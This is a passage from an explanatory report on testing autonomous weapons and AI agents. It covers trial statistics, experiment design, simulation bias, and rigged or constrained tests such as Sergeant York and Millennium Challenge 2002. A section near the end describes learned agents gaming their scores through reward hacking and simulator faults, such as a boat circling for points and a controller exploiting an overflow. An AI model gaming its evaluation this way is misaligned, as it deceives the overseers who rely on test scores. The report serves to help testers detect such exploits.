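| Choice | Gripen E, 3 June 2025 | MQ-20, 18 January 2026 | Chinese drones, 2022 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human opponent | Pilot in a Gripen D | Pilot in an undisclosed type of aircraft | Pilot on the ground, by remote control |
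| Equipment | AI had the newer model | Different aircraft | Two small fixed-wing drones |
| Target data for the AI | Own sensors, some data missing | Live infrared sensor | Sensors on board or on the ground |
| Weapons | Simulated, pilot cued to fire | One simulated shot | None mentioned |
| Reported result | Manoeuvres and firing cues | One simulated kill | AI stayed behind until the team stopped the fight |

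As far as public sources show, the Chinese dogfight did not lead quickly to routine flight testing. According to the 2025 review from China's flight test establishment, most AI work in aviation is still limited to laboratory demonstrations, without comprehensive validation in real flight.

### What drone racing does better

Drone races are a useful contrast to the aircraft trials because the rules settle most of the design choices and the winner is clear. In 2023 *Nature* published the results of Swift, an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich, which won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. That 60 percent win rate, against named opponents on a known track, is a more precise result than any published from the aircraft trials.

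Conditions for the two sides were even more equal at the Abu Dhabi race of April 2025. According to TU Delft (2025), the Dutch university whose team won, the organisers designed the track and hardware and built the same drone for the AI teams and the human pilots. The software received images from a single forward-facing camera, similar to the view that human racing pilots use. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* reports that the Delft drone first beat 13 other AI teams and then won a knockout tournament against the human finalists, reaching 95.8 kilometres per hour. Its opponents included three former world champions of the Drone Champions League.

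A knockout measures skill less precisely than Swift's 25 races. If each round were a single race, a drone that wins 60 percent of its races would beat three opponents in a row about 22 percent of the time (0.6³). The Delft drone may have been much better than its opponents, or only slightly better and lucky.

Racing also leaves out most of what makes an opponent dangerous. The gates are fixed, and Czech Technical University's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)* notes that the AI teams had track maps and training data in advance. A human pilot can fly faster or take a tighter line, but can't hide or lay an ambush. The event also included a race between several autonomous drones, where other aircraft got in the way. A different team, TII Racing, won that race, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* (2025). One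 race can't show why, but it does suggest that speed on a clear track and skill in traffic, which is much heavier in combat, are separate abilities.

### The most informative stage, or mostly novelty?

People who most value trials against human opponents can point out that this is the only stage before combat in which somebody's job is to make the system fail. Testers cannot try every situation, but opponents can narrow the search by watching the system and targeting whatever looks odd. An enemy will do the same later, with more time and a stronger motive.

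Sceptics can point out that the trials held so far have been few and short, and that the developers usually arrange and announce them. The opponents may also be meeting the system for the first time, which can make it look better than it is. A pilot who had fought Falco for a month would have expected the head-on shots that beat Banger. Engineers may also be unable to repeat a failure and find its cause, because a pilot never flies quite the same turn twice. With a hundred thousand simulated runs, they can at least measure how often the system fails.

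The sceptics are largely right about the aircraft trials. The Gripen and MQ-20 flights were useful mainly as tests of whether sensors, software and aircraft worked together, and a cooperative pilot would have been enough for much of that. The flights are weak evidence against using human opponents in trials, because there is no sign that their opponents had the freedom and practice that made the Marines so effective.

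More live flights would help, but they are an expensive way to let pilots practise. It would be cheaper to stop the agent from learning, let several pilots fight it in a simulator for a few weeks, and pay them for each new way they find to beat it. The testers could then use their few live flights to test the tricks that worked, some of which will turn out to exploit errors in the simulator rather than weaknesses in the agent. The pilots will also miss any weakness that the simulator leaves out, so the live opponents should have some flights in which their only instruction is to win.

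## How many trials are enough?

The number of trials needed depends on how reliable the system has to be and how much risk of being wrong the testers will accept. Once they have chosen both numbers, they can work out the simplest case with a few lines of algebra.

### Trials without a failure

If the interceptor succeeds with probability *R* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *Rⁿ*. An interceptor that is only 90 percent reliable has a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that an interceptor is more reliable than that. Its chance of succeeding 22 times in a row is slightly less than 10 percent. Testers therefore say that 22 straight successes show 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence.

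To show reliability *R* with confidence *C*, testers need enough trials that *Rⁿ* ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because ln(*R*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

Jose (2023), in the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, calls this the success run theorem and says it is one of the most common ways to justify sample sizes in pass-or-fail tests.

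| Reliability to show | Confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

The documentation for *reliability*, a software library for engineers, also gives the last figure. At 95 percent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate that testers will tolerate, so each extra nine in the required reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes ten times as many trials.

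Confidence describes how often the test would pass a system that isn't good enough. It is not the probability that this interceptor is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. An interceptor that is 95 percent reliable, above the 90 percent requirement, would pass the 22-trial test only 32 percent of the time. The formula no longer applies after a single failure, and Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, warns against lowering the confidence level afterwards so that the system passes. Testers can instead decide in advance how many failures to allow, using a version of the calculation described in JMP's *Statistical Details for the Reliability Demonstration Calculator*. For 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, they need 38 trials if they allow one failure and 52 if they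 allow two.

Testers have to choose the number of trials before the first one. Suppose they plan 22 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then extend the test to 38 trials with one failure allowed. This gives an interceptor that is exactly 90 percent reliable two chances to pass, so it passes about 14 percent of the time instead of 10.

### What a 5–0 win shows

The same formula also gives the lowest success rate consistent with *n* wins and no losses, which is (1 − *C*) to the power 1/*n*. Heron's agent beat a human pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight contest, so at 95 percent confidence its chance of winning a fight was at least 0.05 to the power 1/5, or about 55 percent. The agent may have been much better than that, but five fights are too few to establish it.

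Even the lower bound of 55 percent is generous, because it assumes that the fights were independent. The agent fought the same pilot five times in a row, in similar engagements. An agent that always beats half of all F-16 pilots and always loses to the other half would win 5–0 about 3 percent of the time if it fought five randomly chosen pilots once each, but half the time if it fought one randomly chosen pilot five times. If every fight with the same pilot goes the same way, five fights provide no more information than one, and the lower bound drops to 5 percent.

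The real fights were probably somewhere in between, since the pilot changed his tactics. To learn how the agent does against F-16 pilots in general, testers should have five pilots fight it once each. Repeated fights with one pilot better show whether a person can learn to beat the agent.

Longer matches can leave doubt too. The racing drone Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champions. If the races were independent, the 95 percent lower bound on its chance of winning a race is about 42 percent, so the result doesn't quite rule out that the champions were better.

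### Choosing the conditions

These numbers mean little if the trials all took place on clear days. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems divides test adequacy into quality, meaning the realism of each test, and quantity, meaning enough different tests to describe how the system behaves. Repeating a test in the same conditions gives some data on how much the results vary, but it doesn't show how the system performs in other conditions. In its discussion of adequacy, the Department sets no minimum number of trials. It wants testers to sample thoroughly across the conditions in which they expect the system to work, which it calls coverage. This is different from "code coverage", the share of a program's code that runs during a test, because the interceptor could run all of its code in tests on a single clear day.

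Jamming is an obvious condition to include in trials. C4ISRNET's *Jammed and confused* (2025) describes an attack-drone trial in Alaska in which one drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed, then crashed into a hill. Neither of the two systems tested performed well under electronic attack, and an official said it was too early to tell why. Flights without jamming would not have revealed this problem, no matter how many succeeded.

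Testing on randomly chosen days is not much better than repetition. If fog occurs on 5 percent of days and jamming on 10 percent, and the two are unrelated, both occur on only one day in 200. Forty trials on random days have an 18 percent chance of including that combination at least once.

In a designed experiment, testers deliberately choose which combinations of test conditions to try. Pentagon regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, which include designed experiments. Suppose testers want to study four factors with two settings each: range to the target, weather, jamming and number of attackers. There are 16 combinations, but the testers can start with eight and fly five intercepts in each. The results here are imaginary.

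| Range | Weather | Jamming | Attackers | Hits out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Clear | Off | 1 | 5 |
| Far | Clear | Off | 4 | 5 |
| Near | Fog | Off | 4 | 4 |
| Far | Fog | Off | 1 | 4 |
| Near | Clear | On | 4 | 4 |
| Far | Clear | On | 1 | 5 |
| Near | Fog | On | 1 | 0 |
| Far | Fog | On | 4 | 1 |

Each setting appears in four rows, so all 40 flights contribute to the estimate for every factor. The number of attackers makes no difference on average, with 14 hits out of 20 either way. The interceptor hits 8 of 10 in fog without jamming and 9 of 10 in jamming without fog, but only 1 of 10 with both. Perhaps jamming cuts off the radar data from the ground and fog blocks the camera's view, so the interceptor can work without either one but not without both. Testers who changed one factor at a time, starting from a clear day without jamming, would never have flown in fog and jamming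 together.

Because the table includes only half the combinations, it can't fully separate a special effect of fog with jamming from a special effect of range with the number of attackers. In its eight rows, fog and jamming are both present or both absent exactly when there is one near attacker or four far ones. To separate the two effects, the testers can fly two of the missing combinations, fog and jamming with four near attackers and with one far attacker. If the interceptor fails there too, fog and jamming are almost certainly the cause. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of sequential testing, in which each round builds on the results of the last.

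The savings grow with the number of factors. With ten factors of ten settings each, testers could never fly every combination, but 121 well-chosen trials are enough to include every pair of settings at least once. Software testers have long used this approach, called combinatorial testing. It works well if most faults need only one or two unusual conditions, but the trials may miss a fault that needs three. Trying a pair once also doesn't show how often the system would work under those conditions.

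Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center have built a tool called CODEX that measures which combinations a set of training or test data covers. They found that machine-learning models performed more erratically on test samples containing combinations missing from the training data. This supports choosing tests by coverage, though the researchers say the method doesn't transfer directly from ordinary software. For example, testers have to divide continuous quantities such as visibility into bands, and it isn't always clear where the divisions should go.

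An automated boundary search can use the results so far to choose the next test condition. Suppose the interceptor reliably catches slow targets and reliably misses those flying at 80 metres per second. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range locates the boundary to within 5 metres per second in four steps, whereas testing every 5 metres per second takes about 16. Each step needs several trials, because one lucky hit would send the search in the wrong direction. Researchers at the Center recommend a similar adaptive approach for electronic-warfare systems that learn, since test facilities can often manage only a couple of thousand runs in a few expensive weeks. They list deciding when to stop as a subject for further research.

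### When a trusted simulation hides a failure

Ten live flights in fog and jamming is a small sample, so testers will want to add simulated flights. Bayesian methods can combine the two by using the simulated results as the starting estimate, or prior, and updating it with the live results. The updated estimate from one test stage can serve as the prior for the next.

Suppose the simulated interceptor hit 950 of 1,000 targets in fog and jamming, but the real one hit 1 of 10. The simulated rate was too high because the simulator models each condition well but leaves out their combined effects. If each simulated run counts as a fraction *w* of a live flight, a standard Bayesian estimate of the success rate is (950*w* + 1)/(1,000*w* + 10).

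| The 1,000 simulated runs count as | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 live flights | 94% |
| 100 live flights | 87% |
| 10 live flights | 53% |
| Nothing | 10% |

If testers give each simulated run the same weight as a live flight, nine misses in ten live flights lower the interceptor's estimated hit rate only from 95 percent to 94. A report that gave only this combined figure would make the interceptor look excellent in conditions where it hardly works. Even if testers give each simulated run only a tenth of the weight of a live flight, the estimate is still 87 percent.

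Testers should therefore check whether the two sets of results agree before combining them. If the true success rate were 95 percent, the chance of at most one hit in ten flights would be about 1 in 50 billion, so the simulator is clearly wrong here. Testers can also build some doubt into the prior. Suppose they allow in advance a 10 percent chance that the simulator is useless in these conditions, in which case any success rate is equally likely. After one hit in ten, the simulator's results would have almost no effect on the estimate, which would be about 17 percent. If the interceptor had hit all ten, their confidence in the simulator would have risen from 90 percent to about 98, and allowing for doubt would have barely changed the estimate.

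Validation is still needed, since live flights in clear weather would never have exposed the error. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends giving earlier data less weight when the system or its environment changes. Its researchers compared several Bayesian ways of combining developmental and operational data on the reliability of the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles. Combining the data helped, but they stressed that the assumptions must be careful and justifiable.

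The Center also tested a method for deciding how realistic each test needs to be. The method weighs each test's cost against how much the test should reduce uncertainty about whether the system meets its requirements. For the vision system of a self-driving car, it reached the target level of certainty with 17 tests costing 1.61 units in total, while using only the most realistic tests took 10 tests and cost 4.34 units. However, all of these tests were simulations, and the method relies on an estimate of how well each kind of test represents real performance. If that estimate is too high for the cheap tests, the testers will reach the target too soon.

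### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose the air force requires that the interceptor attack a friendly aircraft on no more than one flight in 100,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 300,000 flights without such an attack, which would take 41 years at 20 flights a day. Forty flights is a respectable number for a live trial, but if none included such an attack, testers could conclude only that the rate is below about one in 14. The Department of Defense acknowledges that many severe failures are very rare and that complete testing before deployment is often impossible.

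Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by limiting where the system operates and splitting the safety claim in two. Suppose the interceptor may fly only in airspace closed to friendly aircraft. An accident then happens only if a friendly aircraft strays in and the interceptor attacks it. If air-traffic records show no intrusions in 2,995 periods, each the length of a patrol, intrusions occur on at most one flight in 1,000. If the interceptor correctly ignores a friendly aircraft in 299 staged encounters, it attacks at most one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives at most one accident in 100,000 flights, with at least 90 percent confidence that both limits hold. The testers need hundreds of staged encounters instead of hundreds of thousands of flights, but the argument fails if real intruders behave differently from the staged ones or if a commander later opens the airspace.

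Engineers could also use formal verification to prove that the software never orders an attack while it is receiving a friendly identification signal, but the proof wouldn't cover a friendly helicopter whose transmitter had broken.

The interceptor's safety monitor, which can override the agent, allows a similar split. If the agent causes danger on at most one flight in 100, the monitor misses at most one danger in 1,000, and the two failures are unrelated, accidents occur on at most one flight in 100,000. Engineers can support the monitor's figure by triggering it thousands of times on a test bench. But the failures may be related, because a false position signal could cause both the agent and the monitor to fail.

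The remaining option is to keep collecting data once the system is in service, through logs, user reports and teams that try to make the system fail. A fleet of 500 interceptors that each fly twice a day would complete 300,000 flights in 300 days. If the real accident rate were one in 10,000, the air force would find out fairly soon, because it would have an accident about every ten days, and each one could kill or injure the crew of a friendly aircraft.

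### Do cheap drones need so many trials?

Fixed sample sizes are arguably too slow for cheap, expendable drones. At 20 trials a day, 299 trials take 15 days, so a developer who releases new software every week would never finish testing one version before releasing the next. CNAS (2025) notes that the failure of a large autonomous system may be a financial and operational risk even with nobody on board, but losing a 2,000-dollar drone is neither. A unit can also make up for poor reliability by sending more drones. If each drone hits 60 percent of the time and they fail independently, three drones have a 94 percent chance of at least one hit.

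Testers can use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a good drone hits 90 percent of the time and a bad one 60 percent. A hit is 1.5 times as likely from the good drone, and a miss is four times as likely from the bad one. Testers start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 after each hit and divide it by 4 after each miss. They accept the drone if the score reaches 9 and reject it if it falls to 1/9. At the start, six straight hits are enough to pass and two straight misses are enough to fail. The test keeps the chances of rejecting a good drone and accepting a bad one to about 10 percent each, and takes fewer than ten attempts on average. A fixed test with similar error rates would need 15 attempts, with 12 hits to pass.

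The argument for smaller samples is strongest when a failure means only a missed target. It is weaker when one cause can defeat every drone at once, because sending three drones doesn't help if jamming makes them all lose their way. Testers still need to run trials under jamming, fog and other conditions that could make all the drones fail together, even if only a few in each. A cheap drone can bring down a helicopter as easily as an expensive one, so a low price doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence that the drone will leave friendly aircraft alone.

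## How can a test favour the system being tested?

A trial that is easier than the mission can mislead testers, however often they repeat it. Cheating, a safety rule, a small budget or an assumption nobody thought to question can all make a trial too easy.

### Where the bias gets in

A learned component's first test may already be too easy, because developers often take the test examples from the same source as the training examples. Suppose they film drones over one airfield for a summer, train the detector on nine-tenths of the pictures and test it on the rest. The test pictures show the same drones against the same hills, and many were taken a fraction of a second after a training picture. A detector that finds 97 percent of these drones might find only 80 percent at another airfield. Testers can check for this by filming drones at a different place and time of year. If the score drops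 sharply, the first score partly reflected how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures.

A simulator built by the developer has a similar flaw. If the engineers believe that attackers never fly below 30 metres, neither their software nor their simulator will deal with attackers that do. The engineers also decide which simulator faults to fix. Because people investigate why an interceptor missed, they notice faults that cause misses, but a fault that causes a hit may go unnoticed for years. Testers can use an independent simulator, and they can also search the developer's change log for edits that raised the score without flight data to justify them.

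With a scripted or cooperative target, an interceptor has to do little more than fly to a predictable place. A drone flying straight at 40 metres per second will travel 80 metres in two seconds, so even crude guidance software can aim for the point it will reach. If the drone instead turns as hard as the interceptor can pull out of a dive, it will end up nearly 40 metres from that point. Testers can compare the targets' recorded paths with those of real attack drones. They should also check what information the system was given, such as when the attack would come or, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials, the opponent's exact position.

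A weak copy of enemy equipment can favour the system being tested, and the flaw is hard to spot because the trial looks realistic. A jamming signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer with a quarter of the enemy's power has the same effect only at half the distance. If an interceptor fails two kilometres from such a copy, the real jammer would probably stop it at four. Testers need to measure the signal that reaches the interceptor and compare it with intelligence about the real jammer.

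Test ranges also tend to have good weather and quiet radio bands. If safety rules forbid flying when visibility is below five kilometres, there will be no results from fog. Ranges also restrict jamming of satellite navigation because it can disturb airliners. Testers can find the difference by comparing the logged conditions with records from the places where the system will be used. The log should include the days when they cancelled a flight.

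The contractor's engineers can improve a test result by helping the operators during a trial. An engineer who tells them when to restart the system, for example, can turn a failure into a short delay. Testers can log all such help and run some trials without the engineers. If the crew does much worse in those trials, the earlier results apply only to a crew with an expert on call.

Testers declare a trial a "no test" when something outside the system spoils it, such as a range radar that breaks down. This is reasonable, but people look harder for reasons to discard a trial after a failure. Suppose an interceptor hits 28 targets in 40 attempts, or 70 percent. The team examines the 12 misses, finds a range fault in five of them and discards those, which raises the rate to 80 percent (28 of 35). If range faults were equally common among the hits and the team had examined those too, it would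 have discarded about 12 of them, and the rate would still be about 70 percent. Counting the discarded hits and misses separately exposes the imbalance. Better still, the person who decides whether a trial counts should not know how it ended.

Choosing measures after the trials can make a system look better than it is in much the same way. A worthless system with a 10 percent chance of looking good on any one measure has a 65 percent chance of looking good on at least one of ten unrelated measures (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anyone with a copy of the test plan dated before the trials can compare it with the final report and see which measures were added or dropped.

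### Rigging and ordinary constraints

Most tests that are too easy result from practical limits rather than rigging, which means changing a trial in order to change its result. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report on fiscal year 2025, lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live testing. For example, a range can't let 30 armed drones dive on a real crew. An air force may not want to switch on its most secret jammer where foreign satellites can record the signal, and few programmes can buy an enemy fighter jet.

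An interceptor that has never faced a hard-turning target is untested against one, whether someone excluded hard turns for safety or to help sell the system. But the reason affects what testers should do next. They can state a genuine constraint in the report and perhaps work around it with a simulation. Someone who rigged one trial, however, may have interfered with others, so testers then have to re-examine the rest of the evidence.

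Signs of rigging include restrictions that hamper only one side, appear after the system starts losing, or are missing from the final report, but none of these is proof. In an older case, the motive was clear. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. The Japanese navy lost four carriers in the actual battle.

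### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a radar-directed, computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The US Army planned to buy 614 of them from Ford Aerospace for about $4 billion to protect its forward troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Whether the gun succeeded or failed depended on the test and on who analysed it.

Some of the earlier testing was less independent than usual. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the contractor and the Army's project manager jointly directed some of the reliability tests, contrary to normal procedure. The Army had abandoned its own plans for those tests because the prototype it received was unacceptable.

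In a six-month test that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested, or 87 percent, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). That figure gives every specification equal weight, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. For example, the system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the 260 the contract required.

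In June, crews fired the gun at remote-controlled F-100 fighters and Huey helicopters over White Sands in New Mexico. John Krings, the director of the newly created DOT&E, wrote that these drones could neither manoeuvre nor hover, so they did not behave like the Soviet aircraft the gun was meant to shoot down. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985) reports that Ford Aerospace claimed the gun destroyed six of seven fast aircraft and all three helicopters. Denny Smith, a congressman who had watched the Army's videotape, objected that the targets had made many more passes than one would infer from these figures. Each test used two guns, and several used two F-100s at once.

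The success rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Shooting down nine of ten drones is a 90 percent success rate, but if the drones made 40 passes (an invented figure), the gun shot one down on only 23 percent of passes. The rate per pass matters more in combat, because a helicopter that survives its first pass may already have fired at the troops below. Smith also complained that Ford's employees were present. Krings replied that their ability to alter the data was "practically zero", which doesn't address whether they could help the crews.

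The operational test, from April to June 1985, compared the Sergeant York with the older Vulcan gun in mock battles. The Army had decided in advance that the new gun would count as effective if air attacks caused 27 to 36 percent fewer friendly losses than with the Vulcan. Three Army bodies and DOT&E then evaluated the results of 51 valid trials, each 30 minutes long.

| Evaluator | Method | Conclusion |
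|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Gave most weight to over 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | Used the set criterion, but dropped some trials | Met the criterion |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Used the trial results | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| DOT&E | Reviewed the same data independently | Did not adequately protect friendly forces |

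The test agency dropped trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat to friendly forces. There is a case for this, because a gun can't reduce losses that would not have happened anyway. But some evaluators already considered the sample too small, and GAO does not say whether the agency set the rule for dropping trials before it had the results. The experimentation centre also changed the analysis afterwards, because conditions varied so much between trials that it doubted the criterion. But engagements within the same half-hour battle are not independent, so 1,200 of them provide less information than 1,200 independent engagements would. The Department of Defense told GAO that the later Army assessments were more favourable because they drew on more and better data.

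All the evaluators had to account for two weaknesses in the gun. Helicopters could hover beyond its range and destroy the forces it was protecting. It was also ready for action at most 64 percent of the time instead of the required 90, and the test agency estimated 33 percent once delays for supplies and administration were included. Krings concluded, as quoted in Time, that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, accepted DOT&E's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985.

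Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. This was true apart from the 22 exceptions, and it was compatible with Weinberger's decision because the gun had largely passed verification but failed validation.

Popular accounts of the Sergeant York make it sound more absurd than this, but *The Sergeant York gun* (Adam, 1987) warns that some of the stories may be untrue, including one that the radar mistook a latrine fan for a target. The official record shows that people could reach opposite verdicts from the same trials by choosing what to count, and that an evaluator outside the Army reached the less favourable one. It doesn't show that anyone faked a kill.

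### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 tested ideas about command rather than a weapon, but it is an unusually well-documented case of controllers restricting an opposing force after it had won. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess whether a headquarters could carry out "rapid decisive operations" with new planning methods. It lasted from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and combined live troops with 42 linked simulations. In the scenario, set in 2007, a blue force representing the United States faced a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf, played by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general.

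According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had said beforehand that the opposing force could win. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Within about ten minutes, 19 ships had sunk, including the aircraft carrier. Kernan told the control group to refloat them.

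Van Riper set out his objections in an August 2002 report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), part of which the Pentagon declassified in 2024. He says the control group worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue and counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. It then imposed or changed other rules. The reasons below come from his report and from Kernan's September 2002 press briefing.

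| What the controllers did | Organisers' reason |
|---|---|
| Barred the opposing force from starting attacks at night | Blue had too few staff to play around the clock |
| Had it expose its air defences to attack and planned to switch off survivors | Real transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours |
| Barred its chemical weapons | There was no time to wait for the area to clear |
| Had its troops surrender two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough forces to attack all four |
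| Gave Blue the location of its commander | Blue had failed to find him |

The night rules changed twice in two days, and one version said that the opposing force would not start ground combat "but Blue may". The explanation for the ban on chemical weapons also changed. On 29 July, Van Riper was told that using them did not fit the character he was playing. On 1 August, the reason given was that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. In September, Kernan cited a lack of time. All three reasons may have been true, but the changes make it harder to believe that any one of them was decisive.

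In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan gave the organisers' defence, arguing that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. Live paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out landings, and ending the event after a few days would have wasted their time. The services also needed the aircraft for operations elsewhere. Some of what the experiment measured did not depend on who won. In one forced raid, for example, the command wanted to know how quickly a headquarters could turn new intelligence into orders.

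He also argued that the sinking was unrealistic. The live ships had to stay in prescribed lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet sat within sight of the shore instead of over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences, which kept attacking civilian traffic. Van Riper's report answers part of this argument. A retired naval officer who was judging the damage learned that a fault in the linked models had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed all hits by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. The officer did not test how working defences would have performed against missiles launched from land and from ships, or how a fleet further from shore would have fared.

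Kernan's reasons justify restarting the exercise, but the fighting after the restart still isn't evidence that the new methods could defeat an enemy who adapts. Van Riper said that from 29 July the exercise director, rather than the opposing commander, set the conditions. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command conceded that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the findings in advance. He told reporters that two of the four main concepts were not ready to use, which would be surprising if the trial had been rigged to approve them all.

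The controllers could have kept both the evidence and the training by recording the first attack as a defeat, with a note about the ships' positions and defences, and then starting a separate training event with the fleet restored.

### Missile-defence tests

The exercise also simulated missile defence, and on 27 July Blue's defences destroyed 12 ballistic missiles in 13 minutes. But because the simulation was tied to real-world systems, the opposing force apparently had to launch such missiles in set periods and with advance notice, although the declassified text omits the details. Over the whole exercise, Blue also fired 67 more interceptors than the Navy would have owned. Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from the defence's success.

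Live tests of missile defence have used scripted conditions too, for more practical reasons. Between 1999 and 2002, the Pentagon attempted eight intercepts in its programme to defend the United States against long-range missiles, and five succeeded. A rocket from California carried a mock warhead towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, where an interceptor was launched to hit it. A radar in Hawaii tracked a radio beacon on the mock warhead, and the system used this track to work out where to send the interceptor.

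The testers used a beacon because no radar of the planned type was positioned to track the middle part of the flight, and waiting for a suitable one would have taken years. They also knew roughly when the target would come and what it would look like, and range safety requirements kept the flight paths much the same from test to test. Philip Coyle, then the director of DOT&E, described limits of this kind in an August 2000 report.

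In the last part of the flight, the interceptor's own sensors, not the beacon, had to find the warhead and guide the collision. The five hits are therefore evidence that the sensors could do so when the interceptor started from the right place. They are much weaker evidence that the whole defence would work. If the eventual radar supplied a good enough track 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), a hit rate of five in eight would fall to about 44 percent.

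### Agents that exploit the test

A learned agent can exploit a mistake in a test even if no engineer has noticed it, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the agent's score. A person rigging the test would have to know which flaw would help.

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the developers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, yet on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

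A fault in the simulator can have the same effect as a bad scoring rule. In the 1990s Robert Feldt used an evolutionary program, which generates many candidates and keeps the best, to design a controller that brakes a landing aircraft with a cable. The simulator scored each candidate by the force on the aircraft, and lower was better. According to a 2020 collection of such cases by Joel Lehman and colleagues, the program found candidates with nearly perfect scores. These controllers braked so violently that they would probably have killed the pilot of a real aircraft, but the force was too large a number for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero.

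If the interceptor's simulator deletes any attacker that leaves the map and credits the interceptor with stopping it, an agent could learn to herd drones over the edge instead of hitting them. A real drone would turn round and come back. Falco's head-on shots in the AlphaDogfight Trials were a milder case, since the rules were public and rewarded them.

Testers should watch recordings of the highest-scoring runs as well as the failures engineers usually study, because exploits show up in runs that score well. They can also compare the score with a measure the agent was not trained on, such as whether the airfield is still usable. If the training score keeps rising while the second measure stays flat or falls, the agent has probably found a loophole. Even after testers close it, the next version may find another.

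### What today's ranges cannot reproduce

DOT&E's chapter on resources for 2025 lists many things that American testers lack. The airspace over the open-air ranges is now too small for the reach of American and enemy weapons. The ranges need more emitters to imitate modern radars and jammers, and more aircraft that can stand in for advanced enemy fighters. The Army no longer has its own fighters for testing air-defence sensors and must borrow them from the other services.

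The Navy's supersonic target drone, the GQM-163, also can't yet fly the evasive paths or steep final dives of some anti-ship missiles. The subsonic BQM-177, the type that carried Hivemind in the Navy's December 2025 trial, needs better jamming equipment to provoke realistic responses from a ship's defences. The Navy is working on both problems.

Simulation only partly fills these gaps. DOT&E says that rival countries develop weapons faster than testers can produce validated models of them, and that the intelligence community had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes. For autonomous systems, DOT&E wants a credible simulated range that can run their actual software and hardware. It also wants shared stand-ins for uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, and safe places to operate several at once.

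These shortages mostly make the enemy weaker than it would be in war, so results tend to favour the system. The chapter is also a request for investment, and it does not estimate how much any one shortage has distorted a particular result.

### Which remedies work?

Independent testers can keep a set of scenarios that the developers never see. This is a good defence against training and testing on the same material, but it weakens as the scenarios are reused. Suppose 20 versions of the interceptor's software are all exactly 80 percent reliable, and the testers try each on 100 withheld scenarios. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87 percent by luck, and the developers will want to field that version. Testers should therefore report less detail after each attempt, replace scenarios regularly and save one set for a single final test.

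CNAS recommends that testers and contractors share validated simulation tools instead of building new ones for each project. This would remove much of the developer's influence over the simulator. But agents from every company could then learn to exploit the same simulator fault, so testers would still want to check results in a second simulator.

An opposing force with an independent leader is still not independent if the controllers can overrule him, as they could overrule Van Riper. Both sides should agree on a written list of restrictions before the trial, and the controllers should log any they add later, along with the score at that moment. Kernan suggested using simulation for much of this work, because simulated forces can replay a failed battle without wasting troops' time.

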